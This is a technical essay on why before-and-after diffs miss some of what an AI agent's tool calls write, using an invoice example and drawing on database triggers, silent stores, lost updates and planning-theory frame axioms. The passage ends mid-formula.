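# What an AI agent's action touches and what it visibly changes

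## Agents, tool calls and the record of what changed

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by using other software to do things like look up records, edit files, update databases and send messages. Comparing the systems before and after an action shows what changed, but it can miss writes that leave a record looking the same. This can happen because the new value equals the old one or because a later step restores the original. The *write set* of an action is everything that the action, or anything it sets off, writes to. The *observed diff* is everything whose value differs between a copy taken before the action and a copy taken after it. The difference between the two matters to anyone who has to approve, audit or limit what an agent does. Researchers in planning theory and program verification studied closely related problems decades before language models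 existed.

### What happens in a tool call

The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", a definition he thinks engineers now share widely enough to be useful. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes a tool as a piece of functionality that the developer tells the model it has access to, such as looking up the weather or issuing a refund. The developer gives the model each tool's name, an explanation of its purpose and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments the tool accepts. A tool call is one request from the model to use one tool.

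Suppose a clerk in an accounts department tells an agent to mark invoice 17 as paid, and the agent has a tool named `mark_invoice_paid`. The exchange then runs as follows:

1. The company's application sends the model the clerk's instruction, along with the list of tools.
2. The model returns a structured request containing the name `mark_invoice_paid` and the argument 17.
3. The application runs the code behind that name, and the code writes to the company's database.
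4. The application sends the code's result back to the model, e.g. a line giving the invoice number and the status "paid".
5. The model either requests another tool call, so that steps 2 to 4 repeat, or writes its answer to the clerk: invoice 17 is now marked as paid.

The model doesn't execute anything itself. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, most tool traffic goes to code that the customer wrote and the customer's application runs, and for those tools the model receives only the schema and the result, not the code. The agent's report to the clerk is therefore based on a name, a description and a returned value. If the code also did something that doesn't appear in any of these, the agent can't report it without checking, and it has no particular reason to check.

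A tool's name can also be misleading. OpenAI advises developers to merge functions that always run in sequence. For example, if an application always calls `mark_location()` after `query_location()`, the developer should move the marking into the query function. This is sensible because it saves the model a step, but the merged tool writes every time it is called, even though its name suggests that it only reads.

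### Invoice 17

The *state* of a system is the value, at one moment, of every item in a description of the system. Items can be database rows, files, settings or messages. A real accounts system has millions of items, but this example uses four: the status of invoice 17, the vendor's bank details, a setting that turns payment alerts on or off, and a notification about the invoice, which does not exist yet. Absence counts as a value, so an item can change from "none" to something else.

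The code behind `mark_invoice_paid` first switches payment alerts off so that staff don't get one halfway through the update. It then saves the vendor's bank details, because the same routine also handles cases where a clerk has entered new ones. Here there are none, so the code overwrites the stored value with itself. Next it changes the invoice's status from pending to paid. The table that stores this status has a *trigger*, a function that the database runs automatically whenever a certain kind of write occurs. This trigger adds a notification that the invoice has been settled. Finally, the code switches payment alerts back on. No money moves, because "paid" is only an entry in a record.

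| Item | Before the call | What the call does | After the call | Different? | In the agent's report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status of invoice 17 | pending | sets it to paid | paid | yes | yes |
| Vendor's bank details | account ending 4402 | writes the same value again | account ending 4402 | no | no |
| Payment alerts | on | switches them off, then on | on | no | no |
| Notification about invoice 17 | none | adds it, through the trigger | "Invoice 17 settled" | yes | no |

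The call wrote to four items. Two of them are different at the end, and the agent's report covers one.

Nothing went wrong in this run. The status and bank details are correct, and the alerts are on. But a reviewer deciding whether to let an agent use this tool unsupervised would surely want to know that it writes to vendors' bank details, which are about the first thing a fraudster would try to change. The two columns of values don't show this, because they would be the same if the tool had no access to bank details.

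*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example. An application approves changing invoice 4711 from pending to paid, a database trigger inserts a notification that nobody approved, and the call returns success. The agent's request is well formed, the connector passes it on and the database carries it out, but none of these successful steps produces a list of what changed. Invoice 17 has the same kind of unapproved notification, plus writes to two further items that even a perfect comparison of before and after would miss.

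### Snapshots, diffs and logs

A *snapshot* is a copy of the state, or a chosen part of it, at one moment. A *diff* is the list of differences between two snapshots. For invoice 17, a diff over all four items has two entries, the status and the notification.

A diff shows changes only in the data that the snapshots cover. If they cover only the invoices table, the diff will have a single entry and match the agent's report exactly. Zhang and colleagues make this point about the common practice of reading a record back after an update, which confirms the requested change to the invoice but misses the notification in another table. The check agrees with the report, but both omit the notification. A diff can also include changes the agent didn't make. If a colleague edits another invoice between the two snapshots, that edit will appear in the diff, and nothing in the snapshots will show who made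 it.

A *log* works differently. Instead of comparing two moments, it records events as they occur. A complete log of writes for invoice 17 has five entries, one more than the number of items, because the alerts setting takes two:

1. payment alerts set to off
2. bank details set to the account ending 4402
3. status set to paid
4. notification added
5. payment alerts set to on

Readers can tell from this list which items the call wrote to, but they also need the starting values to tell which items ended up different. Entry 2 looks the same whether or not the account number is new.

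Most serious databases keep a log of this kind for their own purposes. PostgreSQL's *Write-Ahead Logging (WAL)* sets out the rule that this widely used open-source database system may alter its data files only after it has logged the changes. The log lets the database recover from a crash, and its entries are hard for an accountant to read, but a redundant write does leave a trace in it. PostgreSQL's *Trigger Functions* explains that the system normally rewrites a row physically on every update, whether or not the data changed, because skipping the check makes updates faster. An administrator can install a built-in function that suppresses updates that would change nothing, but it adds a little time for every row, so it is worth using only where such updates are common.

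Two other kinds of record are also called logs but contain less, and one is a log of tool calls. The Model Context Protocol, a shared interface through which many agents reach their tools, recommends that applications log tool usage for audit. For invoice 17, such a log might hold one line with the tool's name, the argument 17 and the result. That line is accurate, but it contains no more about bank details than the agent's report does.

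The other is a log that filters out writes without effect. PostgreSQL's *CREATE TRIGGER* includes a sample that records an update to a table only if the old and new rows differ. If this trigger were on every table in the example, it would record the status change and both switches of the alerts setting, since each switch changed the value. It would omit the rewritten bank details. It would also omit the notification, because the trigger runs only on updates and a new row is an insertion. So someone who finds a table named "audit log" in a company's database still has to check which writes it records.

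### Transactions

A database *transaction* is a group of writes that the database treats as a single step. A program opens the transaction, makes its writes, and then either commits, which makes all of them final, or rolls back, which cancels all of them. Other users see none of the writes until the commit.

PostgreSQL treats each statement as its own transaction unless the program opens a larger one. If the code behind `mark_invoice_paid` wraps all its writes in one transaction, no other program reads the payment-alert setting as "off". Otherwise, each write commits separately, and alerts are off for everybody for a few milliseconds. A separate program that reads the setting in that interval, for a different invoice, will skip an alert it should have sent. In both versions the setting is "on" before and after the call, so comparing snapshots from those two moments cannot show which version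 ran.

Rolling back also undoes only changes in the database. Had the tool emailed the vendor or charged a card, cancelling the transaction would not recall the email or return the money. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, observe that effects on the outside world generally cannot be rolled back and may become visible before the agent's larger task has succeeded or failed. They also strictly separate what happened in the world from what the agent's software observed. In one of their cases, a program requests a payment and the acknowledgement never arrives. The payment either went through or it did not, but the software can only treat the outcome as unknown, and if it tries again it may pay the invoice twice. Invoice 17 is simpler because everything happens inside one database and the result comes back. Even so, a returned "paid" is an observation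 of only one item, and the other three have to be checked another way.

### Triggers

The notification in the example comes from a trigger. Triggers are the main reason someone who has read the tool's code could still be wrong about what it writes. Whoever wrote `mark_invoice_paid` may not have known about the notifications table. Somebody else attached the trigger to the invoices table, perhaps years earlier, and it runs whenever any program updates an invoice.

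A trigger runs inside the same transaction as the statement that set it off. If either fails, the database cancels the effects of both. PostgreSQL's *Overview of Trigger Behavior* adds that a trigger's function may contain commands that set off further triggers, with no direct limit on the length of the chain. Because it runs inside the transaction, a trigger can also read values that programs outside it cannot. In the invoice example, the trigger runs while payment alerts are off, so if its function read that setting, it would get "off", even in the version of the code that hides the value from every other program.

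A database trigger can also respond to a write that changes nothing. A developer can tie a trigger to one column, so that it runs only when an update names that column as a target. In PostgreSQL, a command that sets the column to its current value still fires the trigger. Suppose the company's fraud team had put one on the bank-details column, to open a case whenever anyone updates a vendor's account. The call for invoice 17 would then open a case, even though the account number stayed the same. A diff would show the new case but no change that explains it. A column's value can also change without firing the column's own trigger, if another trigger alters the value before the row is stored.

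### What someone responsible for the agent needs to know

The read set of a call is every item whose value it reads, and its *footprint* is the read set and the write set together. Reads don't appear in a diff. The example raises three questions for anyone accountable for what the agent does.

A developer declaring a tool's footprint could list only "status of invoice", add the bank details and the alerts setting, or try to include what every trigger might do. A longer list is more accurate but harder to read.

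In this small case, a diff omits two of the four items the agent wrote to. A log misses anything it doesn't cover. How, then, can anyone check a footprint?

How can an agent's actions be limited, without relying on the code to behave correctly, so that it can mark an invoice as paid but can't touch the bank details, or so that its writes are held until someone has looked at them?

These questions arose early in planning theory, the study of how a program can choose a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. A planner has to predict the whole state after each action, so it needs information about what the action leaves alone as well as what it alters. The questions also arose in program verification, the attempt to prove that software meets its specification, because nobody can prove much about a program without knowing which variables the procedures it calls might modify.

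## Writing to something versus changing it

The call for invoice 17 wrote to four items and changed two of them. We can use three sets to describe how such counts relate in general. Two describe a single run of an action, and the third describes the action across every state it could start from.

### Write set, diff and effect set

Let a be an action, meaning a tool call with its arguments fixed, such as `mark_invoice_paid` with the argument 17. Let s be the state just before a runs and s′ the state just after, and let s(x) be the value of item x in state s. All items here hold stored values.

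- W(a, s) is the write set of a when it runs from s.
- D(a, s) is the observed diff of that run, i.e. every item x for which s(x) ≠ s′(x).
- The *effect set* E(a) contains every item that a would change from at least one starting state. It is the union of D(a, s) over all states s, supposing that a runs alone each time.

Suppose nothing else writes to the system between the two snapshots, and W(a, s) includes every item the call writes to, directly or through triggers. Then D(a, s) ⊆ W(a, s), i.e. the call wrote to every item that ended up different. If an item x is outside W(a, s), nothing wrote to it between the snapshots. A stored value stays the same until something writes to it, so s′(x) = s(x), and x isn't in the diff.

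This holds for every starting state, so the union of the diffs is contained in the union of the write sets: E(a) ⊆ ⋃ₛ W(a, s). Neither inclusion holds in reverse in general. An action that only sets x to its current value has the write set {x} from every state, but all its diffs are empty, so its effect set is empty too.

The write set of a single run may not include all of E(a). For example, a tool that emails a reminder if an invoice is overdue has the outbox in its effect set, but it writes nothing there when run on an invoice that isn't due yet. Even a complete log of one run can therefore omit something that the same call would change later.

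For invoice 17, the write set is {status, bank details, alerts, notification}, the diff is {status, notification}, and the effect set E(a) is {status, notification, alerts}. The status and notification are in the effect set because they are already in one diff. The bank details are not, because this call brings no new ones, so the code saves back whatever it found from any starting state. The alerts setting is in the effect set because the code finishes by setting alerts to "on", whatever they were before. If a manager had switched them off for the weekend, the call would switch them on again, and a diff from that starting state would include them. If the code instead saved the earlier setting and restored it at the end, alerts would drop out of E(a).

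The result for the bank details holds only when the arguments are fixed. The same routine also accepts new details if a clerk has entered them, and a call that carries new details is a different action, whose effect set includes the bank details. Anyone approving a tool rather than a single call therefore also has to take the union of the effect sets over all possible arguments.

### The awkward cases

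The table gives the main ways the sets differ for an item x. Code that sets x to 5 does so unconditionally unless otherwise noted.

| What happens to x | In the write set? | In this diff? | In the effect set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code sets x to 5, and x was 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| The code sets x to 5, and x was 5 already | yes | no | yes |
| The code sets x to x | yes | no | no |
| The code saves x, sets it to 5, then puts the saved value back | yes | no | no |
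| The code sets x to 5 only if a condition holds, and it doesn't | no | no | yes |
| Another program changes x during the run, and the call never writes to it | no | yes | no |
| The call changes x, and another program changes it back | yes | no | yes |

Suppose some code sets x to 5 when x is already 5. A tester who compares snapshots from before and after a run can detect that write by starting with x at 3 instead. But no starting state will reveal code that sets x to itself, or that changes x and restores it before the run ends.

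The two rows that include another program break the condition that a is the only writer. In one row, the diff attributes that program's change to the call, and in the other it omits a change the call made.

### Silent stores

Writes that change nothing are common, at least among *stores*, the machine instructions that write values to memory. In *On the Value Locality of Store Instructions* (2000), Lepak and Lipasti call a store silent if the value it writes matches the one already at that address. They counted silent stores in eleven benchmark programs. They ran eight ordinary programs, including a compiler and an image compressor, on two instruction sets, and the other three on a simulated machine with four processors. The share of silent stores ranged from 20% in a Lisp interpreter to 68% in a simulator. It was 56% in a commercial database handling twelve streams of transactions at once,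 which was the benchmark most like an accounts system. Lepak's thesis gives roughly 40% as the general figure.

These numbers depend partly on how the program was compiled. The Lisp interpreter's share was 20% on one instruction set and 34% on the other. They also describe individual machine instructions, so they don't show how often a business tool rewrites a vendor's bank details without changing them. Redundant writes do happen at that level, because software libraries that translate between a program's objects and database rows often generate updates that set columns to the values they already hold. PostgreSQL's documentation warns that detecting these updates in the program that sends them isn't always easy, or even possible.

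*Temporally Silent Stores* (Lepak and Lipasti, 2002) studies stores that return a memory location to an earlier value. The paper counts a store only if it restores a value that another processor had observed earlier. In seven programs on a simulated four-processor machine, between 0.34% and 5.4% of stores met this condition, while 22% to 68% were ordinary silent stores, which write the value already in memory.

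The typical example is a lock, a variable that a program sets to "held" while it uses something that others mustn't touch, and sets back to "free" when it has finished. Snapshots taken before and after both show the lock as free and omit the "held" value, which is what keeps others out.

Lepak and Lipasti wanted to reduce the cache misses that processors cause one another when they write to shared memory. They looked at pairs of writes in which the first changes a value and the second restores it. Delaying the first write until the second arrived, so that no other processor saw the temporary value, removed at most 3% of these misses, because the two writes were often too far apart for a processor to hide the interval between them. Letting other processors see the temporary value, then announcing that the old one was back, removed up to 42%.

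### The ABA problem

Programs that share memory often need to know whether another program has written to a value since they last read it. They commonly use *compare-and-swap*, an instruction that takes an expected value and a new value, and writes the new one only if memory still holds the expected one. A program reads x, computes a result, and saves it only if x still has the value the program read.

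The instruction compares values, so the swap can still succeed if other processes have changed the value from A to B and back to A, as Aghazadeh and Woelfel explain in *On the Time and Space Complexity of ABA Prevention and Detection* (2015). Programmers call this the ABA problem.

For example, suppose a list of waiting jobs holds A, B and C, with a shared pointer to the first one. Program 1 starts to remove A. It reads that A is first and B is second, then pauses. Program 2 removes A and B, then puts A back at the front, leaving A, C. Program 1 resumes, finds that A is still first, and sets the shared pointer to B. But B is no longer on the list, and its memory may already hold something else.

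The opposite mistake is also possible. Aghazadeh and Woelfel describe processes that wait for an event by rereading a flag until it changes. If somebody raises the flag and resets it between two reads, the waiting process misses the event.

One remedy, which IBM introduced, is to store a tag beside the value and change the tag at every write. If the value changes and later changes back, its tag will still be different. RISC-V, an open design for processor instructions, supports this in its *"Zacas" Extension for Atomic Compare-and-Swap (CAS) Instructions*, where one wide compare-and-swap covers both a pointer and the counter that serves as its tag.

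Another remedy is to watch the address for writes. A program reads a value and reserves its location, and a later *conditional store* succeeds only if nothing else has written there since. *"A" Extension for Atomic Instructions* explains that RISC-V's designers preferred this to compare-and-swap partly because it monitors all writes, not only changes of value. A Microsoft developer blog post (2018) describes the same behaviour on an older processor, the MIPS R4000. Its conditional store fails even after the two kinds of write that never appear in a diff, when another processor writes back the value already there or changes the value and then restores it.

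Aghazadeh and Woelfel study how much memory and time it takes to detect a write to a location. They define a register whose read operation returns the value and a flag that is true exactly when some process has written to the register since the reader's previous read. If tags can grow without limit, one ordinary register is enough to build it. If every register has a fixed size, a system with n processes needs at least n − 1 of them, even to track a single bit. If compare-and-swap objects are also allowed, an implementation with at most t steps per operation still needs at least (n − 1)/t fixed-size objects or registers. They also construct a version that needs n + 1 registers and a constant number of steps, so the bound for registers is nearly exact.

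For a database table this is hardly an obstacle. At a billion updates a second, a 64-bit counter on a row would last over five hundred years. Aghazadeh and Woelfel acknowledge the argument that errors from reused tags are very unlikely in practice, but find it unsatisfactory as theory. The tag turns a write into a change. If every item has a version number that goes up with each write, comparing version numbers before and after a run gives the write set, provided that the call is the only writer. But somebody has to set up the counter beforehand, because it can't be reconstructed from two copies of the values alone.

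### Why a write that changes nothing can matter

Imagine that a reviewer runs `mark_invoice_paid` on invoice 17, finds only the status and the notification in the diff, is content with both, and approves the tool. The case against relying on that diff goes as follows:

1. People rely on an approval in later runs, while other programs are working on the same data, and at every moment during a run.
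2. A diff compares the two ends of one run.
3. A write that leaves both ends alike can still make a difference in a later run, to another program, or in between.
4. So a diff with nothing objectionable in it doesn't, by itself, support the approval.

Premise 2 is true by definition, but premise 3 needs examples, and the bank details provide one. Next week, an agent could mistake the account number in a fraudster's email for the vendor's new one and pass it to the tool. The same routine that overwrote 4402 with 4402 would then overwrite it with the fraudster's number. In the run the reviewer examined, the redundant write was the only sign that the tool could overwrite the account number, and the diff omitted it.

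For the effect on other programs, the standard example is the *lost update*. Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues (1995), in *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels*, write it as a history of reads (r), writes (w) and commits (c), numbered by transaction:

r1[x=100] r2[x=100] w2[x=120] c2 w1[x=130] c1

Both transactions read 100. The second adds 20 and commits. The first then adds 30 to the 100 it read earlier and commits 130. If they had run one after the other, the total would be 150, so the second transaction's addition was lost.

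The same thing can happen to the vendor of invoice 17, with a write that is supposed to change nothing:

1. The call reads the vendor's account number, 4402.
2. A colleague, whom the vendor has told about a new bank, saves account 7731 and commits.
3. The call saves the number it read, 4402, and commits.

The account number was 4402 before the call and is 4402 after it, so the diff has no entry for it. But the colleague's correction is gone, and the next payment will go to the old account. The call can never change the bank details when it runs alone, whatever the starting state, but here it overwrote a change the colleague made while it was running.

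Wrapping the call in a transaction doesn't necessarily help. Berenson and colleagues show that lost updates remain possible under READ COMMITTED, one of the standard levels of isolation between transactions. A stricter scheme, *snapshot isolation*, prevents them with a rule called first-committer-wins. A transaction may commit only if no other transaction that committed during its lifetime wrote to any of the same items. Under this rule the colleague's correction survives, but the database aborts the call and invoice 17 stays pending. If the call had not written to the bank details, the two transactions would have had no item in common and both could have committed. Berenson and colleagues also define a conflict as two transactions using the same item when at least one of them writes to it, even if the write leaves the value unchanged.

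Agents may make lost updates more frequent. An Internet-Draft by Jurkovikj, a proposal for discussion among internet engineers, describes how these occur in web interfaces. Typically, a server gives records no version marker, ties the marker to one format of the record, or doesn't check it when an edit arrives. Jurkovikj thinks automated agents that act as editors make the problem worse. That seems plausible, because when an agent fetches a whole record, deliberates for half a minute and sends the whole record back, someone else has plenty of time to edit the record in between.

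If each write to the alerts setting commits separately, another program can read "off" during the call and skip an alert about a different invoice. A diff can't show the missing alert, even if the snapshots cover the outbox, because the message is absent both before and after the call. If the call crashes halfway, alerts stay off until somebody notices. A diff of that run would show the change, but the clean diffs from earlier runs would not have shown that this could happen.

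Here, wrapping the whole call in one transaction solves both problems. A reviewer can ask for that specific change, but only if they know about the write.

A critic could most reasonably reject premise 1, because an approval doesn't have to cover more than one run. In Zhang and colleagues' system, an approval covers one execution from the current state, and the first attempt uses it up. Later runs need their own approvals, so most of that part of the argument no longer applies. The design also makes explicit what sort of record the approver is judging, because somebody decides in advance, for each database or service, whether to compare records of individual writes or only net changes. If the approval for invoice 17 lists the new status and the notification, it will match the net changes exactly but not the individual writes, because those also involve the bank details and the alerts.

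A complete log of writes would have helped the reviewer more than the diff did, but like the diff, it covers only one run. If the code had been written to save bank details only when there were new ones, the log for invoice 17 would not have included them either.

### Two objections

Some will reply that only outcomes matter. The best evidence for this is from hardware research. *Characterization of Silent Stores* (Bell, Lepak and Lipasti, 2000) states that a processor can safely eliminate a silent store. If a machine can drop a large share of its writes and still compute the right answer, it is hard to see why anyone should be told about those writes.

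However, the processor in Lepak and Lipasti's design first reads the old value, compares it with the new one, and writes only if they differ. This reduced the number of times the cache had to write modified data back to memory by 33% on average, and by 81% in one program. The processor repeats the comparison every time the instruction runs, even if the last run was silent. A reviewer who approves a tool on the basis of a diff is instead inferring from one silent run that the next will be silent. Lepak and Lipasti also assumed a single processor, so no other processor could observe the missing write.

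Hardware designers also separate permission to write from whether a value changes. On RISC-V, a compare-and-swap always requires write permission, even if the comparison fails and memory keeps its old value. The processor may then write the old value back or not write at all.

If "outcomes" includes effects on later runs and on other people's work, then the objection is right but no longer counts as an objection. The lost account number and the missing alert are outcomes in this sense, even though neither is a difference between the two snapshots.

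Reporting every write can bury the important ones. A reviewer who receives two hundred lines for each call, most of them recording that a value stayed the same, will soon stop reading. A write set shortens the report because it lists items, so a thousand writes to one counter make a single entry. Choosing which items to show shortens it further. Any write to a vendor's bank details deserves a line, whatever the value, while a "last viewed" timestamp probably doesn't even when it changes. Hiding every write that left a value unchanged is a bad filter, because it would hide such writes to the bank details and still show each new timestamp.

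Removing the write is often the better remedy. If the developer of `mark_invoice_paid` moved the code that saves bank details into a separate tool, the report would be shorter, the colleague's correction would be safe, and the company could refuse the agent access to that tool.

### Never disturb, or put back afterwards

In 1994 Weld and Etzioni, two researchers at the University of Washington, made a related distinction for software agents in *The First Law of Robotics*. The title comes from Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. One of their examples is a program told to bring disk use below 90%, which succeeds by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up. They gave the planner two kinds of constraint so that it could avoid such plans without having to weigh every possible one.

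Let S₀ describe the world at the start and Sⱼ the world after the j-th of the plan's n actions. Let C be a condition, such as "file f is compressed", and let θ replace its variables with particular things, such as f with one particular file. The symbol ⊨ means "guarantees".

- A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every θ and every j from 1 to n, S₀ ⊨ Cθ implies Sⱼ ⊨ Cθ.
- A plan satisfies restore(C), for a goal G, if, for every θ, S₀ ⊨ Cθ implies that either Sₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ.

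A dont-disturb constraint applies after every action, while restore applies only at the end. Both are measured against the starting state, so the agent doesn't have to repair what was already wrong. Dont-disturb overrides the user's goal, so an agent that can free disk space only by deleting protected files should refuse. The goal overrides restore, because Weld and Etzioni consider tidiness secondary to a direct order.

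Before adding an action to the plan, the planner compares each of its effects with each dont-disturb constraint. If deleting `paper.tex` would violate a constraint, the planner can still allow the deletion if the effect was already true at the start. It can also prevent the effect, if the effect depends on some condition, or keep the constraint true in another way, here by copying the file to tape first. Otherwise it must drop the action and look for another. For restore, it plans for the goal first and then adds cleanup steps, so a plan to print a compressed file becomes uncompress, print, compress. It skips any cleanup step it can't achieve. Weld and Etzioni admit that this can leave a mess that a different plan would have avoided.

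One of their examples doesn't fit the definition. They say dont-disturb(P ∧ ¬P) forbids the agent from changing whether P is true. But P ∧ ¬P is a contradiction, so no consistent starting state guarantees it, and every plan satisfies the constraint under the definition. Imposing dont-disturb(P) and dont-disturb(¬P) separately gives the ban they intend.

The two constraints correctly give different results for the payment alerts. If an agent switches alerts off, marks the invoice as paid and switches alerts back on in three separate actions, the plan satisfies restore("alerts are on") but violates dont-disturb("alerts are on"). If a single tool performs all three steps, the plan satisfies both constraints, because Weld and Etzioni assume that actions are indivisible, which leaves only the states before and after the call to examine. Merging functions that always run together, as OpenAI advises,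 would therefore hide the violation without changing what happens to the alerts.

Weld and Etzioni also assume that the agent knows the whole starting state and is the only cause of change. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) still lists this assumption among those that define classical planning. With no other programs, there can be no lost updates, and letting an action through because its effect was already true is harmless. Weld and Etzioni call weakening these assumptions the most important question they leave open.

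Neither constraint stops the agent from rewriting the bank details. "The account is 4402" is true before, during and after the redundant write, so the plan satisfies both dont-disturb and restore. Both constraints apply to an item's value, so preventing an agent from writing to the item at all requires a constraint on writes.

Even for values, the planner's test works only if each action's description lists everything the action changes. Weld and Etzioni require this of whoever writes the descriptions, much as earlier planners required lists of the facts that an action adds and deletes. Whoever described `mark_invoice_paid` would have had to know about the trigger on the invoices table.

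## How planning theory states what an action leaves alone

Weld and Etzioni's planner can protect a file or a setting only if it can work out what is true after each action. Most of those facts were true before the action, and the action's description doesn't mention them. In 1969, the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes found that these unchanged facts don't follow from a description of what the action changes.

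McCarthy and Hayes tried to prove that someone could carry out a plan to look up a person's number in the phone book and then dial it. Schubert recounts in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus* (1990) that they wrote plausible axioms for the preconditions and effects of both actions but still couldn't complete the proof. The axioms didn't rule out the possibility that looking up a number makes the caller's telephone disappear.

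### Frame axioms

McCarthy and Hayes used the *situation calculus*, a logical language for describing actions. In its current form, a *situation* s is a history, i.e. the sequence of actions so far, and do(a, s) is the history that results from adding action a at the end. A fact whose truth can vary takes the situation as an argument. Let mark(i) stand for a call of `mark_invoice_paid` on invoice i that brings no new bank details. Its main effect is then:

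Paid(i, do(mark(i), s))

Suppose that vendor v's account number is 4402 before the call. It doesn't follow that it is 4402 afterwards, because a world in which every call also erases all bank details would satisfy this formula just as well. To exclude that world we need a *frame axiom*, which states that an action leaves a fact as it was (→ means "implies"):

Account(v, n, s) → Account(v, n, do(mark(i), s))

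This frame axiom keeps the vendor's number in place. Another has to ensure that a number that wasn't the vendor's before the call doesn't become the vendor's after it. Every other fact that the call leaves alone needs frame axioms too.

Soutchanski (2025), in *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, estimates that A actions and F facts require about 2 × A × F frame axioms in the worst case, since each action may need one axiom for a fact staying true and another for it staying false. An agent with 50 tools, in a system described by 200 facts, would need about 20,000. If each tool changes four facts, only 200 of the 10,000 pairs of tool and fact involve a change, so the total hardly drops. Every new tool adds up to 400 more axioms, and somebody has to think of them all. The *frame problem* is how to state what actions leave alone without this list. Baral and Son (2007), in *Languages and Theories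 for Systematically Designing and Analyzing Autonomous Agents*, list among the field's early lessons that logic can express what changes fairly easily and briefly, but that expressing what doesn't change is either hard or long-winded.

Schubert adds that many frame axioms are false when other agents are around. Somebody may walk off with the telephone while the caller reads the phone book. Likewise, a vendor's account number may change during a call to `mark_invoice_paid` if a colleague saves a new one.

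### Assuming the fewest changes

One shortcut is to write only the effects of actions and add a general rule to choose the history with the fewest changes among those that fit these effects. A vanishing telephone would be an extra change, so the rule excludes it without any axiom about telephones.

In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, then at Yale, found a simple story in which this goes wrong, now known as the *Yale shooting problem*. A turkey is alive and a gun is unloaded. Somebody loads the gun, waits, and fires at the turkey. Firing a loaded gun kills the turkey, so it should die. But the effects also fit a history in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait, for no reason, and the turkey survives. Both histories contain two changes, so the rule allows both.

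It does worse in the version that Schubert (1994) uses in *Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite*, where firing also empties the gun:

| Action | Expected history | Rival history |
|---|---|---|
| Load | gun becomes loaded | gun becomes loaded |
| Wait | no change | gun becomes unloaded |
| Fire | turkey dies, gun becomes unloaded | no change |
| Total changes | 3 | 2 |

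Here, a rule that counts changes picks the wrong history. Formal versions of the rule usually compared sets of changes instead, and that comparison ranks neither history above the other.

The same can happen in an accounts department. An agent releases a hold on an invoice, waits overnight, and starts a payment run that pays every invoice without a hold. The expected history has two changes, the hold's release and the payment. A history in which the hold comes back by itself overnight and the run skips the invoice also has two changes, the hold's release and its return.

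Anyone who treats a diff as a full account of a call makes a similar assumption. For invoice 17, the shortest history that leads from one snapshot to the other has two writes, but the actual history had five.

### From a change back to its causes

The story of the turkey lacks an axiom stating what can unload a gun. Andrew Haas proposed such axioms in 1987, and Schubert developed the idea and named it *explanation closure*. An explanation-closure axiom lists every action that could have produced a given type of change. In Schubert's main example, if a robot was holding an object and no longer holds it after action a, then a was either putting the object down or dropping it.

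If the robot walks across the room with a box, we can prove that it still holds the box. If it didn't, then by the axiom the walk would have been an act of putting down or dropping, but walking is a different action from either. The proof uses no axiom about what walking leaves alone, and the same argument works for painting, pushing and every other action the robot can do except putting down and dropping.

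Auditors reason this way too. Suppose a vendor's account number can change only through a call to `update_vendor` or a call to `mark_invoice_paid` that carries new details. If the number on Tuesday differs from the number on Monday, the auditor looks for one of these calls. If a complete record of that period contains neither, the auditor can conclude that the number stayed the same throughout, without comparing snapshots.

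In Schubert's version of the turkey story, a loaded gun can become unloaded only if somebody fires it, unloads it or spins its chamber. Nobody does any of these between the loading and the shot, so the gun is still loaded and the turkey dies. If the shooter spins the chamber before firing, the proof fails, as it should, because the chamber may have stopped at an empty slot.

These proofs also need an assumption about which actions took place, which Schubert calls *action closure*. Schubert argues that this requires practical certainty rather than omniscience, and that people often have such certainty about one room over a short time. A planner can also arrange to have it, for example by keeping others out. But colleagues can edit a company database through a web form, and jobs that run at night can change it too, so the record of actions would have to include these as well as the agent's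 calls.

Explanation closure saves a lot of writing because, as Schubert observes, few actions change any given fact, while each action leaves many facts unchanged. Schubert therefore argues that the closure axioms are about as long in total as the effect axioms, but presents this as an empirical claim about how people naturally describe actions, not as a theorem.

They also allow for partial knowledge. We may be certain that an object breaks only if the robot drops it, even if we don't know which objects are fragile. Similarly, a company may know that only three of its 50 tools have permission to write to the vendors table, even if it doesn't know exactly when each of them does so. That is enough to conclude that the other 47 don't change bank details directly.

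### Reiter's successor-state axioms

Schubert wrote closure axioms by hand. According to *Explaining Explanation Closure* (1996), he thought there was little chance of automating this because the axioms depend so much on the domain. In 1991, Ray Reiter showed how to derive closure axioms from the effect axioms, given one strong assumption, and how to combine both kinds of axiom into a single formula for each fact.

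F(s) means that fact F holds in situation s. In the example, F is "invoice i is paid". Besides mark(i), the example includes a tool reopen(i), which sets invoice i back to pending. In the formulas, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".

1. Collect every condition under which an action a makes F true, and join them with "or" into one formula, γ+. For "paid", γ+ is a = mark(i). This gives γ+ → F(do(a, s)).
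2. Do the same for the conditions under which a makes F false, and name the result γ−. For "paid", γ− is a = reopen(i). This gives γ− → ¬F(do(a, s)).
3. Assume that both collections are complete. Then if F was false and becomes true, γ+ must have held: ¬F(s) ∧ F(do(a, s)) → γ+. And if F was true and becomes false, γ− must have held: F(s) ∧ ¬F(do(a, s)) → γ−. These are explanation-closure axioms.
4. Rearrange the last formula into F(s) ∧ ¬γ− → F(do(a, s)). This is a frame axiom that covers all actions at once. Combined with step 1, it gives γ+ ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ−) → F(do(a, s)).
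5. For the opposite direction, suppose that F holds after a. By step 2, γ− is false. By step 3, either γ+ holds or F was true already. So γ+ ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ−) holds.

Steps 4 and 5 together give the *successor-state axiom*, where ≡ means "if and only if":

F(do(a, s)) ≡ γ+ ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ−)

In words, a fact is true after an action exactly when the action makes it true, or when it was already true and the action doesn't make it false. Reiter also requires that γ+ and γ− never both hold, because otherwise steps 1 and 2 would make F both true and false.

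For the status of an invoice, the axiom is:

Paid(i, do(a, s)) ≡ a = mark(i) ∨ (Paid(i, s) ∧ a ≠ reopen(i))

For payment alerts, suppose that the tools on and off switch them directly (∃i means "for some i"):

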